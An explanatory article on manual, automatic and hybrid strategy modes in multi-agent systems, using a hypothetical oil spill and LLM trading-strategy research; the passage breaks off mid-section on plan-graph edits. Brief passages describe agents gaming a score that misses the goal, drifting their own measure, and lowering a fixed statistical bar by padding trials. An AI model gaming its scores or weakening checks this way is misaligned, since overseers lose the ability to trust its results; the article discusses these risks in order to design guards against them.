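# Manual, automatic and hybrid strategy modes in multi-agent systems

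## What the three modes are and which decisions they cover

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents or robots, each with its own role, that work on a shared task. The agents may be programs that run on a large language model (LLM, the technology behind ChatGPT), drones, warehouse robots, trading programs, or a mixture. To work together, they need a strategy that sets which goals come first, how the task is split, which agent takes which part, and which rules all of them follow. In manual mode, a person supplies the strategy; in automatic mode, the agents work it out themselves; and in hybrid mode, people and agents both shape it, under a rule about who decides what.

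### Where strategy ends and execution begins

Many LLM-based systems share a basic layout. An orchestrator, which is either an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task and assigns the parts to specialist agents. The specialists can call outside programs, known as tools, such as a weather service or an ordering system. They also store results that the others need in a shared memory. The designer still has many choices to make within this layout. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems in which people work with LLM agents, lists several, including whether the members work in sequence or in parallel, whether they exchange messages immediately or with a delay, and whether information passes through one centre, down a hierarchy or directly between members.

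In a hypothetical oil spill, a tanker leaks 20 kilometres off a coast, and a response officer gives a team of agents the goal of running the first three days of the response and keeping as much oil as possible off the shore. The orchestrator divides the work among four specialists. A drift agent runs a model of wind and current to estimate where the slick will be every six hours. An ecology agent ranks stretches of coast by how badly oil would damage them. A logistics agent looks up which boats, skimmers (machines that lift oil off the surface) and booms (floating barriers) are available. A planning agent then reads all three results from the shared memory and drafts a response.

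In the draft, booms go to the estuary first and the marina second, and skimmers work the thickest part of the slick. No aircraft sprays dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into droplets, within five kilometres of the shellfish beds. These priorities, assignments and rules are the strategy, and each governs many later actions. The logistics agent then executes the strategy by booking two boats, sending them coordinates and ordering fuel when one runs low.

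What counts as strategy depends on the agent's role. The orchestrator treats "protect the estuary" as one assignment among several, but for an agent that has to place two kilometres of boom in a tidal channel, it is a goal that needs a small strategy of its own. A workable test is what else would change if the decision changed. Swapping one boat for an identical one changes only a booking, while replacing skimmers with dispersant changes the work of almost every agent, and the chemical can't be removed from the water. The choice to use dispersant is therefore strategic, even if it reaches the system as a single command to spray.

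### Three questions that separate the modes

To find the mode of a decision, ask who proposes the strategy, who chooses it, and who can change it once work has begun.

| | Automatic | Manual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | Agents | A person | Agents, a person, or both |
| Who chooses? | Agents | A person | Whoever the rule names for that decision |
| Who can change it during the work? | Agents | A person | A person, and agents within set limits |

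Automatic mode still starts from a human goal, but no person is involved between the goal and the result. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), a study for the US Coast Guard, similarly describes autonomous systems as formulating several courses of action and selecting one to meet objectives they did not set. A system is hybrid only if a person has some part in the strategy, such as the power to move the booms from the estuary to the marina. A switch that ends all work doesn't count, and since nearly every automatic system has one, counting it would make the term "hybrid" too broad to be useful.

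In manual mode, the officer supplies the priorities, assignments and rules, for instance by editing a plan graph (a drawing of the subtasks and of which one needs which result), and the agents carry them out without the officer steering each boat. Zou and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which a person gives clear instructions at the start and the agent follows them, from supervision, in which a person watches the work and adjusts it as it goes. Both can begin with the same human plan, but the officer adjusts it for changes in the weather only under supervision.

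Hybrid mode covers the most cases and needs the most careful definition. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes a representative version, in which the agent acts alone on routine, reversible decisions and asks before decisions that have a high impact or depend on the owner's preferences. The paper also describes an "autonomous" and an "interactive" mode, but neither is fully automatic or fully manual. The autonomous agent still asks its owner when it reaches the limit of its permissions. The interactive agent still proposes the plan and the owner approves selected actions, so it counts as hybrid on the three questions above. The design separates mode from ability, so a highly capable agent can run under close control. A mode change that reduces the agent's authority may take effect at once, while one that extends it needs the owner's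 approval through a channel outside the model. The paper is a proposal without a working system, so it shows how a designer defines these modes but not how well the design would work in practice.

Back at the spill, the officer might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who chooses | Who can change it later | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often to rerun the drift forecast | Agents | Agents | Agents | Automatic |
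| Which stretch of coast to protect first | Agents | Officer | Officer; agents may reorder minor sites | Hybrid |
| Whether to spray dispersant | Officer | Officer | Officer | Manual |

A mode therefore applies to a particular decision rather than to the team as a whole, and it can change over time. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) treats autonomy as a continuum from full human control to full machine autonomy, and a system may move along it as conditions change. The officer might let the agents reorder minor sites overnight and take that power back in the morning, when the television crews arrive.

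### The older scales

The idea that control comes in degrees is much older than LLMs. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is still a standard reference. Divers were close to the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs by itself. The practical course was to let a computer take control for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitored it, reprogrammed it or took over.

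With one laboratory arm of that period, the operator chose the strategy and the computer decided only how many times to turn a nut. The operator recorded a string of commands for taking the nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, then pressed a single button. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a force that the operator had set, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again; otherwise the arm moved on to the box.

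Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels between such arrangements. Their original table filled three pages, and later writers usually cite a condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists the available options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
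| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects this |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 1 is the manual mode, levels 2 to 6 are hybrid, and level 10 is automatic. At levels 7 to 9, the choice is also automatic, but a person who learns of it soon enough may still reverse it.

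Levels 5 and 6 in the table differ in what happens when the person does not respond. If the spill team recommends dispersant at three in the morning while the officer is asleep, no one sprays at level 5, but the aircraft takes off at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns, not in who decides. Moving from level 7 to level 9 does not speed up decisions, and it removes much of the person's chance to spot a mistake.

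The ten levels apply to the task as a whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The spill team might collect satellite images and forecast the drift automatically, leave the choice of sites to the officer, and then book the boats automatically. Its level of automation would be high for every function except deciding.

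Giving a person the decision also secures less control than it appears to when agents control every earlier step, and the officer in this profile may not notice. Slides that NASA hosts give an example from the cockpit, where a display can show all the nearby aircraft or only the one that is likely to be the greatest threat. The pilot decides in both cases, but in the second the automation has already done most of the judging. Similarly, if the drift agent maps one threatened bay and leaves out two others that it rated less likely, the officer's "manual" choice covers only the bay on the map.

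Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed an order for evaluating a design. Designers first consider its effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. This order is sensible, but someone deciding whether to spray dispersant would want to consider the consequences of a mistake much earlier.

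### A scale for AI agents, and what one number leaves out

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by how much human involvement they require, rather than by how far a machine can take them over. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels. At H1 the agent handles the task alone; at H2 it needs a little human input; at H3 person and agent work as equal partners; at H4 the agent needs substantial human input to finish; and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suited to automation and tasks from H3 upwards suited to augmentation, meaning technology that strengthens a person's work.

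This scale is easy to confuse with the 1978 one because higher numbers here mean more human involvement, whereas on the older scale they mean more automation. The scale is most useful before anyone builds anything. Booking a boat is probably at H1, ranking damaged habitats closer to H3, and talks with an angry fishing cooperative at H5. An agent meant for H3 needs good ways to communicate with people, which an agent meant for H1 mostly doesn't need.

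Both scales divide a task between a human and a machine, which loses information when there are many agents. The spill team has an orchestrator and four specialists, and each could carry out any of the four functions at a different level, so there are up to twenty settings. An average of these is not useful if the setting that matters is the orchestrator's power to drop a site from the plan.

A more serious problem arises between agents. Suppose every specialist works at level 5 and asks for approval before it acts. The logistics agent asks to send all the available boom to the estuary, and the officer agrees. The planning agent asks to leave the marina until the second day, and the officer agrees to that too. Each request is reasonable, but together they leave a ferry terminal unprotected, a strategy that nobody proposed or approved. Every agent still scores 5, because the scale doesn't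 cover decisions that arise only from the combination of requests.

A single scale also doesn't show which person decides, and approval from the wrong official is of very little use at any level. Zou and colleagues include arrangements with several people as well as several agents, and a real spill would involve a port authority, an environmental agency and the ship's insurer. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) therefore makes "who" a separate part of its design, alongside when a person comes in, what that person may do, and which channel the request comes through.

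### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot proceed with a decision until that person acts, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can intervene. In the older table, the officer is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6, with a deadline for intervening.

The literature uses "human in the loop" loosely. For Scaraggi and colleagues, it means that a person takes an active part in most, if not all, control decisions, which they consider mandatory where safety is critical. Cheng and Cheng use it for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in only when risk, uncertainty or policy calls for it. Following Natarajan and colleagues, they reserve "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person remains the main decision-maker. So a supplier who promises a human in the loop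 may mean an officer who settles every question, or one whom the system contacts twice a day. Asking whether a particular decision can go ahead without a person removes the ambiguity. The same officer can then be in the loop for dispersant and on the loop for boat movements.

Being on the loop is an oddly demanding job. The US National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), observed that automation was creating more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Scaraggi and colleagues consider the arrangement right where constant human control would be unfeasible or too demanding. A team of agents that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour is plainly such a case, but whether the person watching could still catch a bad decision has to be measured.

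### Measuring precision, flexibility and oversight

Precision is how closely the strategy and its execution match what the person intended. It can be measured by listing the requirements in the officer's brief, then counting how many the plan meets and how many the boats meet. The two counts can differ because the boats may not carry out the plan as written. Neither count covers intentions the officer didn't write down, but the number of corrections the officer makes before accepting a plan reflects some of them. Precision is also separate from quality, so a team that follows a bad brief exactly still gets a full score.

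Flexibility is how well and how quickly the system adapts to situations that nobody specified beforehand. To measure it, testers introduce a surprise, such as a change in the wind or a broken skimmer, and record how long the team takes to find a workable new strategy and how much extra oil reaches the shore in the meantime. The surprise must be something the plan doesn't cover, because otherwise the test measures how well the agents follow the plan.

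Oversight is a person's actual ability to notice a bad decision and change it in time. Testers can plant known errors in a trial run and count how many the person stops. The result is a product of two chances:

P(error stopped) = P(person notices it) × P(person reverses it in time, once noticed)

If the officer notices 80 per cent of the planted errors, but the boats have already acted in half of those cases, oversight is 40 per cent. An approval button does not raise this figure by itself. The cause of a low figure also matters, because an officer who has lost track of the slick needs a different remedy from one who understands it but has forty requests waiting. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined different levels of automation in a control task that changed as it ran. It looked separately at performance, workload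 and situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is going on.

The three measures conflict mainly because review takes time and precise rules reduce flexibility. When the wind turns at three in the morning, an automatic team can issue new orders within minutes, before anyone has looked at them. A checkpoint, where work pauses until a person has reviewed it, restores the officer's chance to object, but the slick keeps drifting during the wait. Cheng and Cheng accept that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency that justified automating, while too little lets unsafe actions through. A rule such as "The booms stay at the estuary until I release them" secures exactly what the officer wanted on Monday, but it also prevents the agents from moving the booms when the oil drifts elsewhere on Tuesday.

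Adding a person to the decision does not reliably improve the result either. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. This average covers too many different tasks to show whether a reviewer would help in the estuary case, but it does show that a reviewer can make results worse.

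Some improvements avoid this trade-off. According to the NASA slides, the problems that grow with the degree of automation shrink when the automation is transparent, because people understand the situation better. A map that shows all three threatened bays, with the likelihood of each, raises the officer's chance of noticing an error without slowing the agents. It does much less for the second factor in the product. If the boats will act in four minutes and the officer needs ten to reach a screen, oversight is zero however good the map is.

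## How agents generate strategies without a person

In automatic mode, nobody reviews the plan before the boats leave, so the agents have to judge strategies themselves. They usually do this by trial and error. They write many candidate strategies, test each one in a simulator or on past data, keep those that score best, and base new ones on them. At the oil spill, the planning agent might draft fifty boom layouts, run each through the drift model, and rank them by how many litres of oil reach the shore.

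### The loop, step by step

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The goal, earlier strategies, notes on what worked | A new candidate, written as a plan or a program |
| Test | The candidate and a simulator or past data | A record of what would have happened |
| Score | That record | One number, or a few |
| Select and vary | The new score and the existing pool | An updated pool, and "parents" for the next round |
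| Store | The candidate, its score and the agents' explanation of it | Notes for later proposals |

The officer's intention shapes this loop through the goal, the test and the score, which are all set before the first round. Precision therefore depends on how well the test and score match what the officer wanted. Flexibility comes from the size and variety of the pool.

Much of the evidence on how well the loop works comes from trading, because a backtest (a simulated run of a strategy on past prices) is quick and risks no money. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a search through a hundred candidates cost about $1.80 with one language model and $6.80 with another, and took roughly 28 to 80 minutes. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

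### QuantEvolve and its varied population

*QuantEvolve* (Yun, Lee and Jeon, 2025), developed at the firm Qraft Technologies, uses agents for the whole loop. A data agent reads the price files and lists the families of strategy the data allow, such as momentum (buying what has been rising) and mean reversion (betting that a price will return to its average). A coding team writes one simple strategy for each family, plus one that buys and holds. Each strategy starts an "island", a population that at first evolves separately from the others.

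In every round, a research agent receives a parent strategy and seven "cousins": two strong performers, three with similar characteristics and two picked at random. It also gets their code, their results and the notes from earlier rounds. It uses these to write a hypothesis, a testable claim about the market, with reasons, objectives and risks. A coding team turns the hypothesis into a Python program, backtests it and fixes any faults. An evaluation team then checks whether the program matches the hypothesis and whether the results support it, and records the lesson.

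QuantEvolve's selection rule keeps the population varied. It sorts strategies into a grid by family, trading frequency, largest fall from a peak and several measures of return. A new strategy replaces the one in its cell only if it performs better, so a cautious strategy that rarely trades doesn't have to beat an aggressive one that trades daily. Rejected strategies go into an archive and can still become parents. The system draws parents with equal weight from the grid and from an island's whole population. The top tenth of each island periodically migrates to neighbouring islands.

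The score that guides evolution is a plain sum:

Score = Sharpe ratio + information ratio + maximum drawdown

The information ratio measures returns above a benchmark, relative to how much that excess varies. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak, entered as a negative fraction, so a 32 per cent fall counts as −0.32.

Yun and colleagues tested the system on six US shares: Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Tesla. The strategies evolved on prices from August 2015 to July 2020, and the best performer over the following two years went on to a final test from August 2022 to July 2025. All the tests deducted trading costs.

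| Strategy, final test period | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares weighted by company size | 0.99 | −33% | 99% |
| Trend rule based on moving averages | 1.10 | −39% | 171% |
| Shares weighted to carry equal risk | 1.22 | −29% | 130% |
| QuantEvolve, generation 0 | 0.99 | −35% | 100% |
| QuantEvolve, generation 100 | 1.11 | −32% | 128% |
| QuantEvolve, generation 150 | 1.52 | −32% | 256% |

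The final result is clearly better than the baselines, but the system gained its entire lead in the last fifty generations. After a hundred generations, it was still behind the equal-risk portfolio on Sharpe ratio and behind the trend rule on return. The six companies are also well-known winners, so even the simplest portfolio doubled its money, and only the differences between rows are informative.

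Around generation 10, the agents added more signals, which raised returns but also deepened the losses. At generation 80 they tried trading pairs of related shares and made no money. By generation 130 they had a simpler strategy with three parts: it buys on momentum, takes smaller positions in more volatile shares, and sells when a price falls a set distance from its peak. Variety seems to have helped, since runs with coarser grids ended with Sharpe ratios of 1.12 and 1.06.

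A second experiment, on futures contracts for two US share indices, is less convincing. The strategy from generation 20 returned 37.4 per cent between August 2022 and January 2024, compared with 31.3 per cent for holding the better of the two contracts. Evolution continued to generation 100, but the later, more complicated strategies did worse in the test period. Nobody could have known in August 2022 to stop at generation 20. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may suffer from data snooping, which means finding patterns only because one has searched so many times.

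### Strategist and its shared library

QuantEvolve's lessons stay within one market, whereas *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to carry lessons from one task to the next. Its strategies are procedures for answering questions. They specify which language models to call, in what order, and with what checks, which amounts to setting the assignments and rules of a small team of agents. A designing agent that runs on GPT-6 writes the procedures, and three much smaller models answer the questions.

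Each procedure is a Python program, or "blueprint", and all blueprints share one interface, so a new one can use any older one as a part. In one example, the smallest of three models decides whether a short program could compute the answer. If so, the question goes to an agent that can run code. If not, the largest model answers several times and the majority answer is used. On a set of logic problems, this blueprint scored 85 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the best existing method, and cost 55 per cent as much.

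Each round begins with a library search, which gives the designer five blueprints that suit the task and five from elsewhere for inspiration. The designer then writes five candidates, including at least one new design, one combination and one reuse, and runs them on three sets of up to 100 questions. It receives the full working from the training set, only the average scores from the validation set, and no results from the hidden set. Every new blueprint goes into the library with its measured performance and notes on when to use it. After ten rounds, a fixed rule returns the candidate with the largest accuracy gain on the hidden set among those that beat the baseline on both the validation and hidden sets. If none does, the rule returns the baseline.

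The baseline is demanding because it uses, for each of 30 benchmarks, whichever of 108 combinations of method and model did best on the training questions. Strategist beats it on 24 benchmarks, counting a win as accuracy more than 2 points higher or cost more than 2 per cent lower, without being worse on the other measure. Average accuracy rises only from 74.0 to 74.7 per cent, while cost falls by 39 per cent, so the gain is mostly in cost. That figure excludes the cost of the search, which runs candidates on questions about 20,000 times per benchmark and pays for itself only if people use the results a lot.

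The library grew to 1,865 blueprints. On ten new benchmarks, the designer skipped the search and picked from five retrieved blueprints, and average accuracy was 81.4 per cent against the baseline's 77.8. On one of these benchmarks, the answers cost 32 times as much. In a separate trial on ten benchmarks, switching off the library cut accuracy from 78.7 to 65.4 per cent. That drop probably overstates the library's value, because the logic problems alone account for 5.4 of the 13.3 points and the version without a library could not fall back on the baseline when its own designs were poor.

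### When the score misses the goal

The loop selects strategies only by their score, so any mismatch between the score and the goal carries over into the strategy. In QuantEvolve's sum, a worst loss of 50 per cent instead of 30 lowers the score by 0.2 points, and a Sharpe ratio 0.2 higher offsets that. An investor whom a 50 per cent loss would ruin would never accept that exchange. If plans for the spill are scored by how many litres of oil reach shore within 72 hours, a plan that only delays the oil until hour 73 gets a perfect score.

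A strategy can also score well because the test period happened to suit it. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes about two dozen campaigns of automated trading research. One strategy, which held options on the S&P 500 index overnight, passed every validation test with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56 per cent of its gain came from the market's own rise. In another campaign, a search through 232 simple rules produced four that passed. Some of the four bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise, so the signal was worthless and the profit came from owning funds that were going up.

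A vague goal makes this worse. "Keep as much oil as possible off the shore" could be measured in litres of oil, kilometres of coast or damage to wildlife. If the agents also choose the measure, they can shift it a little each round towards whatever the last plan did well. QuantEvolve limits this by using a fixed score to decide what survives, although its research agent writes the objectives for each hypothesis. Zhang's system goes further and freezes the mission, costs, tests and number of trials before the first proposal, and any change starts a new campaign. Freezing a goal stops it from shifting but doesn't correct one that was wrong at the start. Neither paper measures how far agents would drift without these limits.

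### Winners by chance

Suppose that agents test 200 strategies, all worthless, and accept any that looks better than chance at the 5 per cent level. By definition, a worthless strategy passes such a test 5 per cent of the time:

200 × 0.05 = 10 false winners, on average

If 200 tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false winner is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) points out that this is the relevant figure because people who generate strategies tend to use only the best one.

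The best of many worthless strategies can also look very good. The standard correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, estimates the score that luck alone would give the best of N trials:

Lucky best = √V × K(N), with K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

V is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 200 trials, K is about 2.8. If the Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest one expected by luck alone is about 1.4, higher than any baseline in the QuantEvolve table.

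An earlier study, *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), shows the effect in a real search. An agent wrote a hundred strategies for a pool of 453 US shares, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for buying and holding. Luck alone could explain 1.21 of that, and the evidence for the rest fell short of the study's threshold. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7 per cent, against 40.8 per cent for buying and holding.

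### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

Having several agents check an answer helps less when their mistakes have a common cause. If three agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. With a common cause, that figure can be as high as 20 per cent, at which point their agreement is no more reliable than one agent's answer.

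Running agents on the same model is an obvious cause of shared errors. All of QuantEvolve's agents use two models from one family, so the team that checks the code has much the same blind spots as the team that wrote it. A note in Strategist's library records that, on one set of trivia questions, a pair of debating agents agreed on the same error in 30 per cent of the misses. The designing agent wrote that note, so the figure is only suggestive.

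Separate runs are not independent either. When Gençay repeated a shorter search five times with one model, all five runs produced the same family of strategies, based on unusually large price moves. All five made money in the later period, but none had strong enough evidence to pass the correction. Because the runs shared a model and a set of prices, their agreement does not amount to five separate confirmations. In the later study, Gençay found that about a hundred trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns, though a second measure gave higher counts.

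### The guards, and what gets past them

The most familiar guard is held-out data, which the search never uses. In one of Zhang's campaigns, an agent devised a rule for selling options on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the discovery data and 3.34 on the validation data, but 0.26 on the final held-out data, and the system rejected the rule. The system can open the held-out data only once per campaign, and only on explicit instruction, so this step is not fully automatic.

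Held-out data becomes a less reliable test the more it is used to select strategies. If all ten lucky winners from the earlier example take a fresh test at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one passes again is 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only the best one takes it. Strategist's winners were 4.3 points ahead of the baseline on the hidden questions used to help select them, but only 0.7 points ahead on the untouched test questions.

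Testing on fresh data also fails to expose a strategy that uses future information. Gençay planted one that used the next day's return, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the original data, 51.5 on the held-out data, and a perfect result after the correction for luck. A language model can introduce future information less visibly, because its training text may describe the test period. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with LLMs. In 51 of them, the test might overlap with the model's training data, and 50 of those did not control for this. QuantEvolve has the same risk, because one of its models has a July 2025 version label and its share test ends in that month.

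The testing software is another risk. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every correction for repeated testing and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio when run in another backtest program. Testing on held-out data in the same program would not reveal the discrepancy.

Fixed selection rules, which the agents cannot edit, address a different weakness, which is that a search over many strategies can select one that did well by luck. Gençay built a correction for this into the search loop, so that a strategy had to beat the best result expected from luck alone, given all the trials so far. With the correction, 36 of 37 searches certified no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. No chosen strategy in either group had later performance clearly different from zero, so the correction made the system claim fewer strategies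 but did not help it find better ones.

Agents can still lower such a bar without changing the rule. The bar depends on both the number of scores and their spread, and adding average candidates shrinks the spread faster than it raises K(N). By the formula above, adding fifty average candidates to a hundred trials lowers the bar by about 14 per cent. Gençay proposes setting a minimum spread in advance and letting the bar rise but never fall.

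Fixed rules also catch only errors that somebody foresaw. Of 138 ideas about bitcoin prediction markets, only one passed Zhang's tests, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. A stricter approach limits what agents can propose. Zhang's agents fill in a form with a fixed vocabulary, and Gençay's cannot select any feature that contains future prices. This is more precise but less flexible, because a person has to extend the vocabulary before agents can propose a good idea outside it.

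These guards can reject good strategies too. A well-documented trend-following method returned 55 per cent over nine held-out years in Gençay's earlier study and still failed to qualify. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of fresh data to provide persuasive evidence, and the market may change in that time.

A critic agent reads each candidate and raises objections. It can spot code that doesn't match the candidate's hypothesis, a flaw that return figures would not reveal. A verifier guides the LLM-enabled search in *EVOQUANT* (2026), and QuantEvolve tells its evaluation team that avoiding future data is the most important constraint. Gençay considers such instructions weak, since a strategy can still use future data if the software makes them available. A critic that uses the same model as the writer may make the same mistakes, and it cannot tell luck from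 skill by looking at the same impressive backtest. Giving the critic more information may make results worse, though the evidence is weak because there were only three runs per setting. When the bar could fall, letting the critic see it raised the share of near-copies from 65 to 69 per cent. When the critic could see the bar but the bar could not fall, the share was 64 per cent.

Few published systems use these guards together. Of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit that included a trading test, 51 per cent deducted no trading costs, 9 per cent corrected for the number of attempts, and the median test covered 12 months. *Automate Strategy Finding with LLM in Quant Investment* (Kou, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a 53 per cent return over a single year for a system that generates, filters and weights trading signals. Zhang sells research tools in this field and used language models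 to classify the papers, but published the supporting quotations so that others can check the classifications. Zhang's own system labels even a strategy that passes every check as permitted for research only, and this restriction is separate from the legal controls on live trading programs.

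## How people put a strategy into a running team of agents

A person who already knows what strategy the agents should follow doesn't need them to search for one. The officer at the oil spill can set limits before the agents draft a plan. The officer can also comment on the draft, redraw it, or call for a procedure the team has rehearsed. These inputs differ in how much they let the agents decide, and the officer can send any of them while the boats are at sea.

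### From a goal to a direct edit

The loosest input is a goal with constraints. A goal alone leaves the team in automatic mode, but each constraint supplies a piece of the strategy. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on unmanned military vehicles, lists five kinds of instruction, each of which puts a different duty on whoever receives it. Applied to the spill, they look like this:

| Instruction | Example | The agents' duty |
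|---|---|---|
| A goal | "No oil in the estuary" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that they can't |
| A plan | "Boom the estuary, then the marina, then start skimming" | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that they can't |
| Something to avoid | "No dispersant within five kilometres of the shellfish beds" | Avoid it, or report that they can't |
| Something to include | "Use the harbour tug at the estuary" | Include it, or report that they can't |
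| A policy | "A hectare of salt marsh is worth ten of beach" | Get the best result by that measure |

A plan that the agents follow "whatever the outcome" gives the officer the most precision and the least flexibility. A policy covers situations that nobody listed in advance, but the officer has to assign a numerical value to things like a salt marsh.

Once a draft exists, the officer can comment on all of it, for instance by writing "Keep 500 metres of boom in reserve". A planning agent then writes a new plan from the draft and the comment. The officer doesn't have to work out which parts need to change, but can't control which parts do. For more control, the officer can select part of the plan graph and comment only on that, so that the planner rewrites nothing else. Direct editing gives the most control, because the officer adds, deletes or reconnects subtasks and ordinary software makes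 exactly those changes. Only direct editing is fully manual, since a model still proposes the new plan when the officer gives written feedback.

People can also edit the messages that agents send one another. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied how people did this with a tool called AGDebugger. Participants most often made an instruction more specific, and less often simplified one or changed the goal of the plan. Making instructions more specific addresses a common problem in agent teams, whose plans are often too vague for the agent that has to carry them out.

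### Calling a play

A play is a prepared strategy with a short name. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, took the idea from sports teams' playbooks. They argued that a supervisor can delegate well only if both sides share a task model, which breaks each task into smaller ones. The aim was to save labour. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) wrote in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that drones in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each at the time, and that the research programme behind the playbook aimed to have one person control at least five aircraft.

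In the prototype that Miller describes, a mission leader chooses one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial". In the task model, this mission has an approach, an attack and a return, and may include an attack on air defences. The leader must add four places: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The leader can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to a planning program, or go down a level and decide, for example, whether the aircraft approach in formation. The program fills the gaps or reports that it can't, perhaps because the target is too far away for the available fuel. The leader could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

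A play specifies the kind of action and leaves the details open. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The players can run in many different patterns, but if the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, it isn't a Hail Mary, even if the team gains ground. Calling the play takes a moment, and each further instruction adds time. At the spill, "Estuary Closure" could mean a boom across the mouth, a skimmer behind it and a crew on shore overnight. The officer gives the estuary and the time, and the agents choose which boats to use.

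The best evidence for plays comes from a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight robots using plays, manual control of each robot's route, or both. They did best with both, although their workload rose slightly. In a further experiment, flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight. A plausible reason is that people watching eight robots had no attention left to choose among the extra options.

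Plays also depend on unstated assumptions. As Miller points out, a captain who calls a Hail Mary doesn't need to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Software lacks such assumptions unless designers build them in, for example by making a drone fly to a set point after it loses its control signal. "Estuary Closure" might trap twelve fishing boats behind the boom if its author never thought of them. The software should flag such a conflict before the play begins, but it can only flag conflicts with rules it contains.

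People can write every play in a playbook and still let software choose among them. Bowling, Browning and Veloso (2004), in *Plays as effective multiagent plans enabling opponent-adaptive play selection*, used a playbook for a team of soccer robots, whose software adapted its choice of play to the opponent.

### One plan graph, changed in four ways

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how people edit plan graphs and tests it with a prototype called AMBIPOM. It classifies each input on three axes. "Mode", which is unrelated to manual or automatic modes here, is whether the person changes the graph directly or gives written feedback. "Scope" is whether the feedback applies to the whole plan or a selected part. "Level" is whether the edit is single, such as deleting an arrow, or compound, such as splitting a subtask in two.

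The spill team's plan could be a graph with five subtasks:

Forecast drift → Rank sites → Plan booms → Write boat orders

List equipment → Plan booms

Each arrow carries a named result. "Rank sites" receives a slick map, for instance, and passes on a list of sites. If P is the current plan, Δ the person's input and S the selected part, the new plan P′ follows from one of three rules:

Direct edit: P′ = apply(P, Δ)

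Feedback on the whole plan: P′ = planner(P, Δ)

Feedback on a part: P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P \ S)

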